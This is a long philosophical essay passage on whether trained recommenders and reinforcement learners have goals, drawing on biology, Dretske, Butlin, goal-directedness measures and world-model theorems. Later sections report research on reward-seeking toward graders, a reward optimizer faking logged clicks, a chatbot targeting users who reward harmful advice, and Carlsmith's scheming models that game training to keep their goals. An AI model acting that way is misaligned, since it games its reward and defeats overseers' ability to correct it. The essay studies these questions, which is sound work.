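Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection can favour one of two traits that always occur together. Every animal that pumps blood with a heart also makes a thumping noise, so on their view selection for the pumping is also selection for the noise. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that biologists could separate the two by experiment, muffling the noise or stopping the pumping while keeping the noise, to see which change harms the animal. His opponents accept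 this method for finding out whether the whisky or the ice makes a drinker tipsy, and Sober sees no reason to reject it for hearts.

We can run the same test on the news site where an outer loop scored policies by the click rate on the second visit. The matching policy kept a politics follower, whereas the football-only policy replaced that reader with a football follower. If we vary the policy and the second reader separately, the click rates are:

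| | Politics follower returns | Football follower arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Matching policy | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Football-only policy | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The outer loop compared the matching policy's score of 0.6 with the football-only policy's 0.9. The whole difference comes from the change of reader, since the matching policy would also have scored 0.9 with a football follower. With the same reader, the football-only policy never scores higher than the matching policy and sometimes scores lower. Sober calls a trait an *adaptation for* doing something if the trait evolved because it was selected for, and it was selected for because it did that thing. In this sense, the football-only policy is an adaptation for replacing the reader.

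Farquhar and colleagues ran something close to this test when they scored recommenders as if readers still had their initial interests. Readers' interests then drifted more slowly, which suggests that the original scoring had selected for some of the drift. The remaining drift did not improve the recommenders' scores. It was a by-product of recommending articles, as a heart's thump is of pumping blood. The same is true of the drift under Carroll's myopic recommender.

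### Proper functions

Ruth Millikan's theory of *proper functions*, set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), makes this kind of history a standard of success. Roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing $F$ if it is a copy of earlier things that did $F$ and exists partly because they did. It need not do $F$ itself; fertilising eggs is the function of sperm, even though hardly any of them do it. A thing can also do something useful without that being its function, as when a nose holds up a pair of glasses.

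Population-based training fits the definition well, because it overwrites the parameters of weak learners with copies of stronger ones. The first recommender that happened to repel unpredictable readers did not have the function of repelling them. If the outer loop copied it because it repelled those readers, its copies do have that function, and they keep it even on a site where nobody leaves.

Gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters and makes no copies, so the theory needs to be extended to cover it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can create functions as natural selection does. Both processes preserve features because of their effects and can build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes. On this view, a connection in a recommender's network has the function of producing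 whatever effect led training to preserve it.

### Dretske's two kinds of cause

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske asks how such a history could explain what a system does now. He distinguishes a *triggering cause*, which sets off a process, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why the trigger has that result. If someone wires a bomb to a car's ignition and the driver later turns the key, the turn of the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. The wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key sets off a bomb instead of just starting the engine.

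A recommender's choice also has both kinds of cause. A reader's arrival triggers the recommender to show a football report, and past training explains why the arrival of such a reader has that effect. The future audience cannot be either kind of cause because it does not exist yet. Past audiences can be structuring causes if changes in them affected which policies training kept.

For Dretske, behaviour counts as action when thought governs it, and this requires a particular structuring cause. According to Butlin, an internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce an output when it is in that state, and the correlation must help explain why it learns this. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers one. The visual state then serves as an indicator of red pellets, which for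 Dretske means that the bird thinks there is a red pellet in front of it.

Dretske's conditions exclude the cooperators in Krueger's prisoner's dilemma, which take no inputs and so have no internal state that tracks anything. The football-only policy fails for the same reason if it ignores its readers. A neural network that infers readers' tastes from their records may meet the conditions, but only because its internal state indicates the *present* reader's taste. The conditions therefore don't require any thought about the audience the article will produce.

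Dretske also requires individual learning. Butlin reports Daniel Dennett's objection that it is unclear why evolution or design could not play the same role. One answer is that too much would then count as an agent, including thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. It is hard to say whether an outer loop counts as individual learning. A company that overwrites its recommender with a better one might say that its recommender has learned, although the old policy learned nothing before the new one replaced it.

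### Beavers and flukes

An organism's *phenotype* is the set of traits that its genes help produce. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins argued that these traits can extend beyond the organism's body. If some genes lead beavers to build better dams, and the resulting lakes help those beavers survive, the genes spread because of the lakes. The lake is a product of selection, just as the beaver's tail is. The dam also changes conditions for fish and frogs downstream, but those changes are side effects unless they influence how well the dam-building genes spread.

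Dawkins applied the idea to parasites as well. The lancet fluke, a flatworm, has to get from an ant into a grazing animal such as a sheep. Infected ants climb blades of grass in the evening and clamp on with their jaws, which makes a sheep more likely to eat them. The climbing is the ant's behaviour, but it is also an effect of the fluke's genes, and those genes spread because of it.

A recommender that drives readers away or changes their tastes resembles the fluke more than the beaver, because it gains by altering what others do. Context swapping in Krueger's unit tests moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, which is like moving each beaver to a lake that another beaver built. Dams would still create lakes, but good builders would no longer have an advantage over bad ones.

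The fluke is a problem for inferring goals from selection. Flukes have been strongly selected for a specific effect on the world, getting the ants they infect eaten by sheep, but few people would say that a fluke wants this, except as a figure of speech.

### The argument from function to goal

The inference from a history of selection to a goal can be set out in steps:

1. Training kept the recommender's policy because earlier copies of it made the audience more predictable.
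2. If training keeps a feature because of one of its effects, the feature has the function of producing that effect.
3. A function sets a standard by which the system's activity can succeed or fail.
4. A system whose activity is subject to a standard about the world has a goal about the world.
5. Therefore, the recommender has a goal about its audience.

Step 1 is a factual claim about a particular system, and it is false of recommenders if training did not reward their drift. Step 2 needs some restriction. Butlin mentions a well-known counterexample in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea's account avoids this counterexample because neither natural selection nor learning preserved the leak.

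The Q-learning agents that cooperated with their past selves are a harder case. They kept cooperating partly because doing so recreated the conditions in which cooperation earned a misleadingly high average reward. This resembles the leak, but the agents' cooperation persisted through learning from feedback, so Shea's account may give it a function.

Step 4 is false as stated, because a heart's activity is subject to a standard but a heart has no goals. Butlin therefore treats functions and goals as two ways of being subject to standards, and asks what kind of history produces a goal.

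### Butlin's extra condition

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak because AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, can meet them even though it only sorts pictures. During supervised learning, some pattern of activity in the network might come to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training would connect this pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation.

According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to *instrumental value*. An agent's outputs must result from a process that includes learning, that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that functions to promote some form of feedback over whole episodes. In Q-learning, for example, the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$ moves in the direction of

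$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward and $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. The middle term passes credit back from later rewards to the actions that made them possible. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is zero, that term disappears, and the update no longer contains any information about where the action led.

A recommender trained only to predict the current click therefore fails Butlin's test, even if the articles it recommends change who visits. Butlin makes the same point about AlexNet. Even if its outputs did affect its later inputs, its learning method would take no account of this. Kasirzadeh and Evans's Q-learning recommender passes the test. It learned to show partisan users articles they disliked, because those articles led to more clicks later.

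An outer loop is a borderline case. It compares scores without recording which article led to which reader. But Butlin accepts *Monte Carlo control*, a method that averages the total reward following each action without representing the states in between, because those states still affect the total. An outer loop's scores can carry the same kind of information. However, Butlin's account of goals also requires a system to store information about how inputs relate to later feedback, and an outer loop that only ranks learners may store none.

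Butlin counts a frozen policy as an agent if the right sort of learning produced it, but Kenton and colleagues generally do not. The two accounts also disagree about bandit algorithms, which Butlin excludes because their choices do not change the state of the environment. Kenton and colleagues look at what a system would have done, whereas Butlin looks at how its actual outputs came about.

Passing Butlin's test would not give a system the goal in step 5. The system's goal would be to obtain more reward over an episode, and a more predictable audience would be a means to that. Butlin adds that the account isn't meant to describe how a person has a goal in mind. A system could have a goal in Butlin's sense without ranking possible audiences.

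### Okasha on treating organisms as agents

Biologists often write as if organisms had the goals that their functions suggest. They might say that a rat kills its injured young because it knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. In *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, an interview on the Big Biology podcast, the philosopher Samir Okasha says this practice takes the reason a trait evolved and treats it as the organism's own goal, "even when it really isn't". He thinks the practice can still be useful. But if the goal is a metaphor, steps 1 to 3 support at most the claim that the recommender behaves *as if* it wanted a predictable audience.

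Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) allows even the metaphor only for organisms with *unity of purpose*. Wilson's review of the book explains that such an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its own fitness. A cactus's spines and its other defences all help it survive, so we can describe the spines as part of its strategy. Some flowering plants lack this unity. Their mitochondria pass to the next generation only through the female line, and certain mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, even though it may grow the organs for doing so. Okasha says in the interview that we then can't say whether the plant is trying to fertilise itself.

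A learner under two loops can be divided in the same way. In Krueger's prisoner's dilemma, the inner loop pushed each agent towards defection while the outer loop copied cooperators. An agent that cooperates 70% of the time might result from both pressures, and neither gives us a single goal to attribute to it. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees and that people are often divided too. If so, conflict between the loops makes the agent's goal harder to identify, but doesn't prove that the agent has none.

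Okasha is more critical of treating natural selection itself as an agent. Selection has no foresight, and it reliably raises average fitness only under restrictive conditions, such as a fixed environment. Unlike natural selection, population-based training has designers who chose it to raise a score, but it has no foresight either. In Krueger's example of five cooperators, it copied a defector just before defection stopped being advantageous. This is a reason to be cautious about calling the outer loop an agent, even where it passes Kenton's test.

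Some critics would drop this vocabulary altogether. *Biological agency* argues that it is theoretically unsound to claim, as some biologists and philosophers do, that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms. The argument from function to goal does not make that claim, since it starts from an explanation by selection. But if the history of training already explains why the recommender repels readers, the argument's defenders still need to say what we learn by adding that the recommender has a goal.

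### Which effect is the function

Suppose the policy has a function. It showed certain articles, which changed the readership. That change raised accuracy, so the outer loop copied the policy. Any of these effects might be its function, and each suggests a different goal.

The same problem arises for theories that use functions to explain what thoughts are about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use it. The main objection, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are not determinate enough to settle its content. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. The signal in its brain might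 mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing".

Williams's chatbot learned to target users who liked red because those users rewarded harmful advice, which raises the frog's problem in a trained system. By Sober's test, there was selection for pleasing users who reward harmful advice, because training would not have favoured targeting users who liked red if they had rated such advice poorly. Yet the chatbot identifies these users by their favourite colour. Millikan would say that its signal represents what the rest of the system needs it to indicate in order to succeed, which here is that the user rewards harmful advice. Karen Neander, who also defends these theories, would say that it represents something closer to what the system can detect, which is that the user likes red.

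Sober's test is less help with the recommender, because each candidate effect leads to the next and the policy loses its advantage if any of them is blocked. The effects could all count as functions, just as a heart pumps blood, thereby delivers oxygen and thereby keeps the animal alive. They can't be grouped together as goals in the same way, because the corresponding goals would lead to different behaviour in new situations. If a better prediction method became available, a recommender whose goal was accuracy could stop driving readers away. One whose goal was a predictable audience would keep driving them away, and one whose goal was to be copied by the outer loop might try to alter its recorded score. If none of these situations arose in training, we cannot work out from the history of selection which goal the recommender has.

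### Carrying out an adaptation

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than trying to maximise fitness. People like sugar because ripe fruit nourished their ancestors, but they still like it when it harms their health, and they are not usually thinking about descendants when they eat it. Similarly, a recommender could favour lurid headlines because earlier ones drove unpredictable readers away, even if nothing in its policy concerned readers leaving.

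The cake example shows that a system's goals need not match the effect for which selection favoured it, so step 4 fails even for systems with goals about the world. Products of selection can still have goals, as the person who wants the cake does. Selection for a predictable audience might produce a recommender that aims to make its audience predictable, one that aims at something else that usually has that result, or one that only follows a fixed habit. All three could earn the same score in training.

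### What history can settle

If a system's goals depend on its history, two identical machines could differ in whether they have goals. Butlin accepts this. If engineers use supervised learning to train a second system to copy a reinforcement learner's recorded behavior, Butlin counts only the original as an agent, even if the two always act alike. Butlin also holds that "swampman", an exact replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

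Many people find this hard to believe, since swampman would apparently ask for water and drink it just as the person would. Butlin replies that theories based only on what happens inside a system when it chooses can't easily distinguish AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. Neither reasons much before producing an output. But DQN presses a button because doing so led to higher scores later in the game, whereas AlexNet's outputs have no such explanation.

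The reply gives a good reason to include history when explaining why a system acts as it does. It is weaker as an account of what the system wants now, because a trait can keep its function after it stops being useful. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the human appendix, which is an adaptation even though it no longer benefits people, who do not need to digest cellulose. Similarly, if the football-only recommender moved to a site where readers came back no matter what it showed them, its policy would still be an adaptation for replacing politics followers, even though it would no longer replace any.

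## What a policy must represent to prefer one world state to another

Suppose two recommenders on the news site have each learned to show everyone football reports, even though a politics follower who sees one leaves for good. The *habit recommender* stores a table that lists an article for each kind of reader, and shows that article. The *forecasting recommender* stores a model of how readers react. For each article, it estimates the chance of a click now, predicts who will visit next, and adds the clicks it expects on that second visit. For a politics follower, the election report comes to 1.2 expected clicks and the football report to 1.3, so it shows the football report. Nobody could tell the two recommenders apart from a log of the articles they have shown.

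Suppose the site starts selling annual subscriptions, and subscribers come back whatever they see. A politics follower arrives whose record is marked "subscriber". If the forecasting recommender's model covers subscriptions, it predicts that this reader will return either way. The football report now comes to $0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$ expected clicks and the election report still comes to 1.2, so the forecasting recommender switches to the election report. The habit recommender's table doesn't include subscriptions, so that recommender still shows the football report.

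The developers could make the two match again by adding a row for subscribers to the table. But each new yes-or-no fact about readers doubles the number of rows, so a table covering 20 such facts has over a million. The forecasting recommender only has to learn how each fact affects what readers do. Sensible responses to many unfamiliar situations are therefore evidence against memorisation.

### Two accounts of wanting

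*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows a long tradition in philosophy and computer science by defining *desires* as representations of a target state to be achieved, or rankings of such states. By this standard, the forecasting recommender has a preference about its audience. It represents two possible next readers, predicts 0.9 clicks from the football follower and 0.6 from the politics follower, and picks an article partly on that basis. The preference is only a means to clicks. If the football season ended and football followers clicked only 30% of the time, the recommender would try to keep the politics follower instead. The habit recommender has no such preference because it does not rank states at all.

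Other philosophers define mental states by behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts accounts of belief based on internal representations with *dispositionalist* accounts, based on how a belief corresponds to what its holder does. Dennett's intentional stance also starts from behaviour. It predicts what a system will do by assuming that the system has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls the general view *interpretationism*. In its pure form, the view is that a system has a belief if we can interpret it as having that belief. Some versions would attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers. Interpretationists like Dennett avoid this by requiring the interpretation to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

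The habit recommender fails this condition because "it shows everyone football" predicts all its choices, while "it wants clicks" wrongly predicts that it will show the subscriber an election report. For the forecasting recommender, "it wants clicks" predicts better. So Dennett's condition and the representational view give the same result for this pair, as long as we count what the recommenders would do in new situations as well as what they have done.

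The two views disagree about a lookup table that contains the right output for every possible situation. The table would behave exactly like the forecasting recommender, so an interpretationist could credit it with the same preference, even though it never compares two audiences. Nobody could store such a table for a realistic readership, so the disagreement makes little difference to what we should expect real systems to do. It still affects whether "preference" describes a mechanism or a pattern of behavior.

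Economists face a similar choice. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) distinguish a literal from a metaphorical reading of "AI preferences". On the literal reading, preferences are rewards, which they note are complex and opaque in modern systems because developers first reward a model for predicting text and then modify those rewards in complicated ways. On the metaphorical reading, preferences are shorthand for coherent choices, which an observer can represent *as if* they maximised some utility function. The second reading is enough for their purposes, just as an auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how brains produce bids.

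On the metaphorical reading, even the habit recommender prefers football followers, because its choices so far fit that ranking. The claim is easy to establish but not very informative. It summarises past choices, and predictions based on it failed as soon as a subscriber arrived.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Two groups of researchers have turned the interpretive view into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* picks outputs that serve some goal. An observer starts with a prior probability for each explanation and uses Bayes' rule to decide which kind the behaviour supports.

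Kenton's group objected that this approach fails for systems with only a few possible behaviours. On a site with 1,000 kinds of reader and two articles, however, a table of which article each kind is shown takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a description of the recommender as seeking later clicks takes 300 bits and predicts the same choices. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the observer will consider the agent explanation $2^{700}$ times as likely as the table. The observer would conclude the same even about a habit recommender that did store all 1,000 rows, because the method uses only descriptions of behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

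Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), ask how much a particular goal helps us predict a system's choices. For a single decision, let $U(x,a)$ be the expected utility of showing article $a$ to reader $x$. Their measure uses a family of imperfect optimisers:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto e^{\beta U(x,a)}$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, it serves the goal more consistently. With $m$ articles to choose from, the score is

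$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid x)\right] - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{m}$$

where the average runs over the readers who come and the articles the system actually shows them. With two articles, the score lies between 0, when the goal doesn't help us predict anything, and 1 bit, when it predicts every choice.

We can apply this to the first visit on the news site. Suppose that half the readers follow football and return whatever they see, while the other half follow politics and leave after a football report. The scores, in bits, are then:

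| | Goal: a click on this visit | Goal: clicks on both visits |
|---|---|---|
| Football-only policy | 0.18 | 1 |
| Matching policy | 1 | 0.30 |

The measure separates a policy that steers from one that doesn't. The football-only policy also scores half a bit for the goal of having a football follower on the next visit. This goal explains what the policy shows politics followers, because whether they return depends on the article, but not what it shows football followers, who return anyway.

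The habit recommender and the forecasting recommender get the same scores because the calculation uses only a policy and a causal model of the site. They would score differently only if we included readers for whom they choose different articles, such as subscribers. A high score for later clicks therefore shows that a steering policy's choices serve later clicks, but not whether the policy compares audiences.

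### Goals as utilities and goals as predictions

*Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians (Levine, 2026), defines goals and beliefs precisely in two ways. Both give the agent a *world-model*, which specifies how hidden states of the world produce observations and how actions change those states. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the current hidden state, which here is the reader's taste. In the definition from economics, the goal is a utility function over whole courses of events, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

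In the tradition of theoretical neuroscience, the goal is itself a probability distribution, $g$, over what the agent would like to observe. The agent picks a policy that gives a low value of

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

The first sum measures how surprising the expected observations $x_t$ would be to someone who believed $g$. The second measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden states $z_t$ from those observations. Levine calls this kind of goal "a prediction the agent works to make true".

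Suppose that a recommender's goal distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to a click. Its expected surprise per visit is then 0.47 bits for readers who click 90% of the time, 1.42 bits for those who click 60% of the time, and 3.0 bits for those who click 10% of the time. Leaving aside what it expects to learn, the recommender should favour the readers who click most often.

If we replaced the goal with the agent's own prediction, an agent that only minimised its expected surprise would seek out the most predictable place it could find. Levine mentions the standard example, a dark and quiet room. The equivalent for a recommender is an audience whose clicks are easy to predict. As with the optimal forecaster, readers who click 10% of the time would suit this recommender as well as readers who click 90% of the time. Minimising surprise is therefore a different goal from getting clicks, even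 though both goals favour football followers on this site.

We can't tell from either definition which goal a given system has. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model and a goal. A recommender that shows football reports to politics followers might aim at later clicks and correctly predict who will leave, or it might aim only at the current click and wrongly predict that politics followers click on football reports 70% of the time. A politics follower with a subscription would help to distinguish the two, since only the recommender that aims at later clicks has a reason to show that reader something else.

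### World models recovered from a policy

Some behaviour is so flexible that a system could not produce it without having learned how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a particular setting. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting a football follower to visit and then a politics follower. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*.

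The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Theorem 1 states that when $n$ is greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof obtains these estimates by giving the policy goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose we want to know how often a reader who follows politics leaves after seeing a football report. Over 100 such trials, the policy can succeed if at most $k$ readers leave or if more than $k$ do, and its first action must show which outcome it is pursuing. A competent policy will pursue the likelier one. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ rises to about 70, readers leave about 70%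 of the time.

When the true probability is 0.7, a policy with a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% gives an estimate within 0.07 of it. If the policy fails 90% of the time, the error bound rises to 0.20, but a depth of 10,001 lowers it to 0.02. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it usually fails. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the goal depth.

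At a depth of 1, the formula gives no useful limit, and a better proof would not provide one. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action. They prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from this agent's policy. If the agent is asked to have a football follower visit next, it only needs to know which article makes this more likely. When the election report drives away 10% of politics followers, the same choice is right whether the football report drives away 70% of them or 20%.

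They conclude that myopic agents do not need to learn a world model, though such agents may still have one, since a system can learn more than its task requires. A "myopic agent" in their sense also differs from a "myopic learner". An agent whose goal is to get a football follower on the next visit is myopic by their definition, but it is trying to change its audience. A learner that gets credit only for the current click has no such goal.

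Richens and colleagues state that Theorem 1 proves a world model is encoded in the policy, but does not show that the agent uses the model or what the agent knows. Nor does the theorem show that any particular network plans. An enormous lookup table that met the assumptions would also contain a world model in this sense. The theorem does not cover most recommenders, because they have one fixed objective instead of taking goals as inputs, and they never fully observe their readers' tastes. Levine cautions that the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt also leaves open whether the recovered causal model exists anywhere inside the agent.

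### What one reward function requires

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much we learn about an environment from being told which policy is best there for a given reward function. They need only one goal, and its reward can be any non-constant function of the state.

Let the reward be 1 whenever the current visitor follows football and 0 otherwise. With two kinds of reader and two articles, there are four possible policies. Harwood and colleagues start from a state of ignorance in which every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. If we swap the effects of the two articles on one kind of reader, the best article for that reader changes too. By this symmetry, each policy is best in exactly a quarter of all possible sites, so learning which one is best gives us 2 bits of information. With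 $n$ states and $m$ actions, the answer is always

$$n \log_2 m$$

bits. With 1,000 kinds of reader and 20 articles, this is about 4,300 bits, whereas a full description of the site would need nearly 20 million transition probabilities.

The information consists of comparisons, such as that one article serves the goal better than the others for a particular reader. It doesn't determine any single probability, so the result is compatible with Theorem 2. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes in a system. A habit recommender with the best possible table has exactly as much of it as a forecasting recommender that makes the same choices.

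### Whether a policy aims at its reward

A policy that compares outcomes might compare them by something other than the reward it was trained on. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing its task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce such agents, because reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it. If trainers press a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, they strengthen its habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, its training will not have given it a reason to press the button.

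The reward on the news site might be the number of clicks in a log. Given the chance, a reward optimizer would write false clicks into the log. A forecasting recommender that compares articles by how many clicks it expects from readers would not, because a false entry does not change what any reader does.

Some people reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward in training. Others cite theorems showing that certain algorithms must eventually learn the policy that gets the most reward. Turner responds that these theorems assume the learner tries everything, and a real-world agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

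It is less clear whether the argument covers policies that plan. In a note from 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches possible futures for the most reward, is a reward maximiser, but considers it irrelevant to systems that people train. He says he has looked at a few model-based algorithms and thinks the main lessons apply to them too, although the choice of algorithm may affect which values an agent acquires.

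*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion, raises the objection that the argument fails even within this limit. A model-free method might train a network that learns a model and plans with it, and that planner might optimise reward. REINFORCE could, for instance, produce the forecasting recommender. This shows that model-free training can't rule out a reward optimiser, but not that one is likely, because an inner planner could compare futures by real clicks, logged clicks or who visits next, and in ordinary training all three may favour the same articles.

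Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which guides what an agent does, from a success metric, which is used in feedback to shape the agent. After training ends, the agent still pursues target states but is no longer shaped by a success metric. In a system that keeps learning, both processes continue. De Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in slides on what reward corresponds to in people. Reward has to be simple enough to provide signals for learning, but also worth trying to achieve. Clicks were a success metric for both the habit recommender and the forecasting recommender, but only the forecasting recommender uses an estimate of clicks to choose what to recommend.

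Redwood Research likewise separates rote patterns, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, from policies that care about how training will score them. One of its categories is a policy that cares only about the return on its current action. With a discount factor of zero, such a policy would fully be a reward-seeker but would still have no reason to change who visits tomorrow.

### Changing what a model believes

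The subscriber example suggests testing whether a policy's choices change accordingly when we change what it believes about the results of its actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changing the models' beliefs about *graders*, the systems that score their outputs. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the ordinary way. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks.

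The opposing authority matters because, if the documents had only described what graders like, a model might have followed them because it assumed that users wanted the same thing, or because it had read so much about that style. The researchers' measure, the *grader gap*, is the difference between the two copies in how often they use a style, and it is positive when each copy follows its grader's preference.

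Researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. In another test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete a task. Its belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in the early one. To check the method, the researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

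This is good evidence that a representation of what the grader rewards guides the later models' choices, because the two copies differed only in what they had learned about the authorities. It is weaker evidence about what the models ultimately want, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A preference about a grader's verdict is also different from a preference about users. To test for a preference about users in a recommender built on a language model, experimenters could teach one copy that football reports drive politics followers away and the other that they keep them. If the copies then showed different articles to the same readers, their choices would depend on the audience they expected.

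### Looking for goals inside networks

Interpretability researchers look for such representations directly. They usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. Then they alter that activity and check whether the network behaves as if the fact had changed. Bush and colleagues (2025), whose work Richens and colleagues cite as a possible case of emergent planning, used this approach on a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by a model-free method. They found internal plans for where the boxes would go, and altering those plans changed the network's moves. This is close to what the representational view requires, though the game is small and has a known set of squares and boxes.

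Evidence about large language models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. They point out that a model can be aware of a grader without seeking its approval.

Richens and colleagues note that when researchers choose in advance which facts to probe for, it can be unclear whether the network or the probe contains the model. In a recommender, a probe might find activity that tracks whether a politics follower will return. To show that this prediction guides the choice, researchers would have to change it from "leaves" to "returns" and see whether the network then picked the election report. If the network still showed football, it would have a prediction about its audience but not use it in the decision.

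## How myopic training can produce policies that act for later outcomes

If training credits each article only with its own click, a recommender gets no reward for attracting easier readers. Such training might still produce something like the forecasting recommender, which chose articles partly for the clicks it expected on a later visit. A myopic training signal limits which results lead to updates, but not what the trained policy computes or what it does once the updates stop.

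### Goals without a time limit

A network rewarded for a result within each episode might learn to pursue that result whenever it occurs. Suppose a company rewards an AI every evening for the stamps it collected that day. An AI with the goal "collect stamps" would get as much reward in training as one with the goal "collect stamps until midnight", and the first goal is arguably simpler because it has no deadline. An AI with that simpler goal might later give up stamps one day to get more the next month.

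In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls this a *beyond-episode goal*, meaning a goal about what happens after the period over which training pressures the model to optimise. He imagines that a model given five minutes for each maths problem might come to want the problem solved, and the time limit wouldn't make it stop wanting this when the five minutes ran out. A model may also learn a limit in units other than clock time. If it learns to finish a task within 100 clicks, those clicks could take minutes or weeks in use. Carlsmith also considers a model that starts with a mix of habits and impulses and settles on a long-term goal when it reflects on what it wants. Some people do this when they think about ethics, though he points out that many never do.

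He doubts this mainly because gradients, which tell the learning algorithm how to adjust the network, reflect only results within the episode. They don't directly push a model towards a beyond-episode goal, and they push against such a goal whenever it reduces reward. For example, the maths model might use its five minutes to write an appeal to the world to solve the problem within a century. Even if this made a solution more likely in the long run, the model would get less reward, and training would make such appeals rarer.

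On the news site, the outcome would depend on whether the recommender ever faced this kind of trade-off during training. Suppose the developers train it on visits drawn at random from an old log. Nothing it shows affects who comes next, so a policy that seeks clicks on this visit chooses the same articles as one that seeks clicks on all visits, and gradients can't favour either. The developers then move the recommender to the live site, where a politics follower who sees a football report leaves and a football follower arrives instead. If the policy that seeks clicks on all visits takes this effect into account, it will show the football report, giving up 0.2 expected clicks now to gain 0.3 on the next visit. If training continues on the live site and credits each article only with its own click, showing the football report earns 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the updates make that choice less likely.

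Developers can also offer such trades on purpose. Carlsmith suggests giving a model that seeks gold coins the chance to sacrifice coins in this episode for more coins later, and training it to refuse. He expects this to work better before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a model that wants coins over all time might refuse the trade so that training doesn't change its goal.

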